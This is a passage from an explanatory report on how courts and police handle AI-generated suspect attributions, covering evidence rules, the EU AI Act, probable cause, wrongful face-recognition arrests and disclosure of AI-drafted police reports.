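Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, another English rule, comes closer to Bellin's idea. If a machine's statement depends on information from a person, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. If an officer's prompt wrongly stated that the caretaker had no alibi, the defence could use this rule to challenge the model's answer. But the rule covers only the accuracy of the input, and a model can reach a false conclusion from accurate facts.

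### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than the admissibility of evidence, which national law still largely governs. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

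The EU AI Act classes several police uses as high-risk, including assessing the reliability of evidence and profiling people during an investigation. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs, enable human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. A police force that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system can take on the supplier's duties. Some attributions, such as blaming a state for a cyberattack without profiling any individual, may fall outside the high-risk list.

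The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Once they apply, a defence lawyer should be able to find a stated accuracy figure for a police tool, which neither American nor English law guarantees. However, a tool with a high overall accuracy figure could still have a high rate of false accusations.

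### How strongly a witness may word a conclusion

A court can also admit an attribution but limit how the witness describes it. Nearly every examiner in the FBI's hair cases overstated the evidence, which shows why such limits are needed. The committee wrote in its note to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702 that forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty, or "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", if their method is subjective. It added that judges should receive an estimate of the error rate where possible.

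The Justice Department has similar rules for its own examiners. A fingerprint examiner may not claim that the method is infallible or that a print came from one finger to the exclusion of all others. Examiners also may not cite the number of examinations they have done in their career as a measure of accuracy. The department writes these rules separately for each discipline, so they do not automatically cover an agent who reports what a language model concluded.

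In 2023 the Supreme Court of Maryland ruled in *Abruquah v. State* that a firearms examiner should not have told the jury that bullets came from the defendant's gun, because studies of firearms identification supported testimony only that the marks were consistent or inconsistent with that gun. The equivalent for an expert using a language model would be to testify that a message is consistent with the defendant's writing, and to add how many other people's writing it would also fit.

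Forensic scientists in Britain often use a scale that ties the wording of a conclusion to the likelihood ratio. The last column below estimates how much a language model would have to be tested to justify each phrase. It assumes that the model names the true author 67% of the time, as Lermen and colleagues' agent did, and makes no false accusations in the test. The rule of three gives the highest error rate consistent with that result.

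| Likelihood ratio | Wording | Error-free test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | About 45 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | About 450 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | About 4,500 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support | About 45,000 |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support | About 4.5 million |

A force that had tested its model on 3,000 such cases could therefore claim "moderately strong support", even if the model's output stated 99% certainty. The figures hold only if the test cases are independent and resemble the case in court. Without suitable data, a witness should not use the scale. In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal criticised an expert for using inadequate statistics to calculate likelihood ratios for shoe marks.

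Phrases such as "moderate support" describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the defendant is guilty. The flag from the insider-threat model had a likelihood ratio of 48, which counts as moderate support. But when the company screened 10,000 employees, three of whom were thieves, a flagged employee had only a 1.4% chance of being a thief. A juror who hears "moderate support" could easily assume the chance was much higher, so the witness should also explain how the defendant became a suspect and how many people the model searched.

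## Warrants, arrests and disclosure before trial

The *Daubert* test and similar rules apply at trial, but police can search a home, arrest someone and keep them in jail long before that. The US Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply when a judge issues a warrant or decides on bail, so Rule 707 would not have kept a language model's answer out of those decisions. About nine in ten defendants in the US federal courts plead guilty rather than go to trial, and a defendant may not know, when deciding on a plea, that a model first suggested their name.

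### Reasonable suspicion and probable cause

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police may stop a person briefly if they have reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts, and not just a hunch, that suggest the person is involved in a crime. They generally need probable cause to arrest someone or search a home, which is a "fair probability" that the person committed a crime or that the search will turn up evidence. A judge who issues a warrant usually decides from the officer's sworn statement alone, without hearing from the suspect.

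Courts decline to put a percentage on either standard. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court repeated that even "more likely than not" is too finely tuned a test for probable cause. An arrest can therefore be lawful even if the person is more likely innocent than guilty.

In England and Wales, police can arrest someone without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and the arrest is necessary. An officer may base that suspicion on what a colleague said at a briefing. A model's answer could therefore contribute to an arrest without the arresting officer knowing that it came from a model.

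### Informants and police dogs

Judges have long had to decide how far to trust a tip. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter that accused a couple of dealing drugs and predicted how they would travel to Florida to collect the drugs. Police watched the couple, and most of what they saw matched the letter. The Supreme Court found probable cause and told judges to weigh all the circumstances together.

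In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Police found the man, searched him and found a gun. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because the accurate description showed only that the caller could see the man, not that the caller knew about a gun.

A model's tip can have the same weakness. If a model names the caretaker and correctly gives his address, car and working hours, those details probably came from the case file and do not support the accusation. The accusation would have better support if the model predicted something not in the file, such as a purchase the caretaker had made, and police then confirmed it. An officer should also be able to point to the underlying facts, because "the model rated him a likely threat" is little better than a hunch.

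*Florida v. Harris* concerned Aldo, a German shepherd trained to smell drugs. Aldo signalled at the door of a truck, and an officer searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. Florida's highest court ruled that the state had to produce records of how often the dog had been wrong on patrol. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling.

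The Court reasoned that patrol records are a poor measure of accuracy. If a dog misses drugs, the officer usually does not search and never learns of the mistake. If the dog signals at an empty car, it may have correctly smelled drugs that were there earlier. In a controlled test, the testers know where the drugs are. When a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such a test, a judge can presume that the dog's signal gives probable cause, unless there is conflicting evidence. The defendant must have a chance to challenge the test, or argue that the handler prompted the dog or that the conditions were unfamiliar.

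This reasoning favours black-box studies of language models over a police force's impression that its tool works well. The same grounds for challenge also apply to language models. An officer who writes "We think the caretaker did it" may cue the model much as a handler cues a dog, and a new version of the model or a file in another language is an unfamiliar condition. But no comparable certification exists for models that name suspects. According to its *Amicus Briefs*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in the case that future investigative techniques would need background research and national standards to establish their reliability.

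The ruling is weaker on false positives. Aldo's training records showed that he always found hidden drugs and performed "satisfactorily", but the Court did not ask how often he signalled at clean cars or discuss base rates. Suppose a dog never misses drugs and signals at 5% of clean cars. If police use it only on cars that already look suspicious, and one in five of these contains drugs, 83% of its signals are right. If they use it on every car at a checkpoint, and one in 200 contains drugs, only 9% are right, although the dog's test results are the same. A judge who weighs all the circumstances can take this into account only if someone explains how the police came to use the dog, or the model, on this particular person.

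The Court also assumed that police have good reason to test their dogs, because false signals waste officers' time. That assumption is less reassuring for a tool that can produce a name for a few dollars, especially if officers do little to check the name.

### Arrests after face recognition

The best-documented cases of police arresting someone based on a computer's suggestion involve face recognition. Face recognition is a different technology from a language model, and its error rates don't measure how often a language model names the wrong person.

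Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, list 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after a false match. The list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2024, and appears to omit a 38-year-old Florida father whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. The known total is therefore at least 15 and probably 16. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower count of at least nine as of March 2026.

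The true number may be higher, since the AI Incident Database reports that some defendants never learned that police had used face recognition. Nobody has published the number of searches behind these arrests, so it is not possible to calculate an error rate from them. The ACLU's complaint for Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, quotes the city's former police chief as estimating that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time.

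The case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, shows how information about a lead's origin can get lost as the lead is passed on. Someone had impersonated customers at banks in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and a member of the list ran a face-recognition search that returned Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. That one search led three police forces to investigate her. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

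### How the match contaminates later evidence

Police often try to confirm a match by showing a witness a set of photographs. The software chose the suspect because he resembles the person on camera, while the others in the set usually resemble that person less. A witness who remembers the culprit's face is therefore likely to pick the suspect even if he is innocent. In a brief for Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, the ACLU (2024) argues that an identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only confirmation came from an officer comparing the two pictures.

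A language model could contaminate evidence in the same way. If it attributes an anonymous threat to an employee based on her writing style, a manager's agreement that the message sounds like her adds little evidence, because the model selected her for that resemblance.

### Why "lead only" policies failed

Many police forces label a match as a lead that cannot justify an arrest by itself. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy, according to the complaint in Osorio's case. An officer who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno, Nevada, later testified that the arrest required corroboration and that there was none, according to the amended complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

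A judge reviewing a warrant application can enforce the policy only if the officer mentions the match and the evidence against it. The ACLU alleges that a Florida officer left out several facts when he sought a warrant for Robert Dillon, who was accused over an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The image was poor, and license plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. The suspect was supposedly a regular customer, but Dillon lived in Fort Myers, at the other end of the state.

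Police in a Cleveland murder case got a search warrant without telling the judge that they had used face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. Another judge later threw out the evidence from the search. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to an anonymous informant's tip, which cannot establish probable cause on its own. Prosecutors appealed, and a brief published by NACDL (2026) shows that the case was still before an appeal court that April.

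In November 2026, the federal judge in Osorio's lawsuit wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found good reason to believe that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. The wording about AI would cover a language model too, but it comes from one trial judge's refusal to dismiss a lawsuit, and at that stage the judge assumes the complaint's factual claims are true. The detective denies wrongdoing.

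Detroit adopted a more specific rule in 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law, and a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of matches in warrants. Detroit's face-recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Detroit had only three known wrongful arrests from these searches, too few to show whether the new rule prevents them.

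The Detroit rule improves on a "lead only" label because it states what does not count as corroboration. A rule for language models could likewise exclude a second model's answer, an officer's impression after reading the same file, and the opinion of a witness who has seen the model's conclusion.

### What police and prosecutors must disclose

If a case continues after an arrest, the defence needs to know how the police came to suspect the defendant. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must hand over favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the outcome. The duty covers evidence that only the police have.

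Prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence has a large gap for people who plead guilty. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can enter a plea agreement without first disclosing evidence that merely undermines a witness's credibility. A prosecutor could argue that a model's error rate belongs in this category, and the defendant might then plead guilty without seeing that rate.

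Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. Calder and colleagues argue that if a model invents part of a witness statement, police should list the faulty draft as unused material even after correcting it. The defence might then suggest that the witness had changed her story, although she never said the invented words. Keeping the interview recording would show what she did say. In the Hertfordshire trial, officers had to disclose every version of each transcript and statement, which added to the workload of police and prosecutors.

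California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, covers police reports written wholly or partly with AI. Such a report must include a notice of the AI use and the officer's signature confirming that its facts are correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and any video or audio the report drew on. A Utah law passed in 2025 also requires a notice and a statement that the author has checked the report.

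These laws address the loss of original drafts. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One, a widely sold program that turns body-camera audio into police reports, did not keep them. Some errors are obvious without the draft. Techdirt recounts a Utah case in which report-writing software produced a report that an officer had turned into a frog, but an invented smell of alcohol would be much harder to notice.

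If a police report includes a notice that AI helped write it, but the AI's draft isn't available, a judge may be unable to rely on anything in the report. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, describes an Arizona man accused of drink-driving at over 100 miles per hour. The trooper's statement ended with a notice that an AI tool had helped write it, but that all the facts came from the officer. A court commissioner could not tell whether AI had written the factual allegations, so he could not find probable cause and released the man, who then missed his trial date. The trooper's notes or dictation might have resolved the doubt.

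SB 524 also omits much of what this kind of attribution requires. It covers reports, so it may not apply when a detective asks a chatbot for a suspect and never mentions the answer in a report. The minimum record it requires doesn't include the prompt or the model version.

### What a defendant needs to test an attribution

To find out whether a model's accusation was sound, a defence expert would need to reconstruct how the police obtained it.

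| Record | What the defence can check |
|---|---|
| All prompts and earlier messages | Whether an officer suggested the suspect |
| Files and web pages the model received | Whether they omitted evidence or contained a false claim |
| Model version and settings | Whether a rerun gives the same name |
| Every answer, including rejected ones | Whether the model named other people or abstained |
| Test results for that version and task | How often it names innocent people |

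The answers that investigators reject can be the most useful to the defence. Suppose a detective runs a prompt ten times and gets the caretaker's name six times, a supervisor's three times and "unknown" once. A report that mentions only the caretaker leaves out four answers that could help the caretaker's defence. A New Jersey appeal court took a similar view of face recognition in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), ordering prosecutors to give the defence information including the software's error rates and the other candidates it had returned.

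Suppliers may object that their software is a trade secret. American courts have disagreed about this even for the same program, TrueAllele, which interprets mixtures of several people's DNA. A California appeal court refused a defendant access to its source code in 2015, while a New Jersey court granted access in 2021 on condition that the defence kept it confidential. Most experts would learn little from a language model's code and billions of internal numbers. They could learn more by running their own test cases on the exact version the police used, without the supplier revealing how it works. A police force would have to secure that access in its contract, before the supplier retires the version.

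Intelligence sources are harder to protect, because the prompt may contain an informant's report. US law lets a judge replace classified material with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. English courts can also let prosecutors withhold sensitive material, but prosecutors must disclose it or drop the case if the trial cannot be fair without it. A summary is a poor substitute for the prompt, because a small change in wording can change the model's answer. An independent expert with security clearance could run the original prompt and report the results without exposing the informant.

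Courts could also require some of this information before trial. In *Suspecting with Data*, Fan (2025) argues that the debate about data-driven searches has focused too much on the Fourth Amendment and that safeguards from evidence law could reduce wrongful arrests and secrecy.

### The case for using untested leads

Requiring full validation before anyone may use a model would also have drawbacks. Calder and colleagues give the example of searching video for a person on a bicycle. A tool may miss some frames, but if watching all the video would take weeks, officers without the tool may find none. A missed frame does little harm if officers remember that the search was incomplete.

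Urgency can justify acting on weaker information. In *Florida v. J.L.*, the Supreme Court left open whether a tip about a bomb must be as reliable as one about a gun. OpenAI's report about the Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend gave the police a reason to act quickly, whatever the error rate of the system that flagged him.

Ordinary tips are unreliable too. Police don't measure a neighbour's error rate before following up what she says, and mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to roughly two thirds of wrongful convictions that DNA testing later overturned in the US. People also misuse accurate tools. The Institute for Justice (2026) examined mistakes involving automatic number-plate readers and found that machines caused about a third, while officers who entered or interpreted information wrongly caused the rest. A model should therefore be compared with what police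 would do without it. But a neighbour can explain how she knows something, and her mistake affects one case, while a widely used model can repeat the same mistake in thousands.

Supporters of using such leads generally accept that police must corroborate them, as did the maker of the software in the Angela Lipps case that Vagle describes. The face-recognition cases suggest that officers should also record where a lead came from and disclose this to any judge who issues a warrant.

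How much corroboration a lead needs should depend on what the police plan to do with it. If a model gives a detective ten names and one is right, it saves her a great deal of work, provided she can rule out the other nine by checking records. If she arrests all ten, she jails nine innocent people. Ruling out a suspect can be quick. Kimberlee Williams, for example, had posted on social media from Oklahoma during the weeks when someone was defrauding the Maryland banks.
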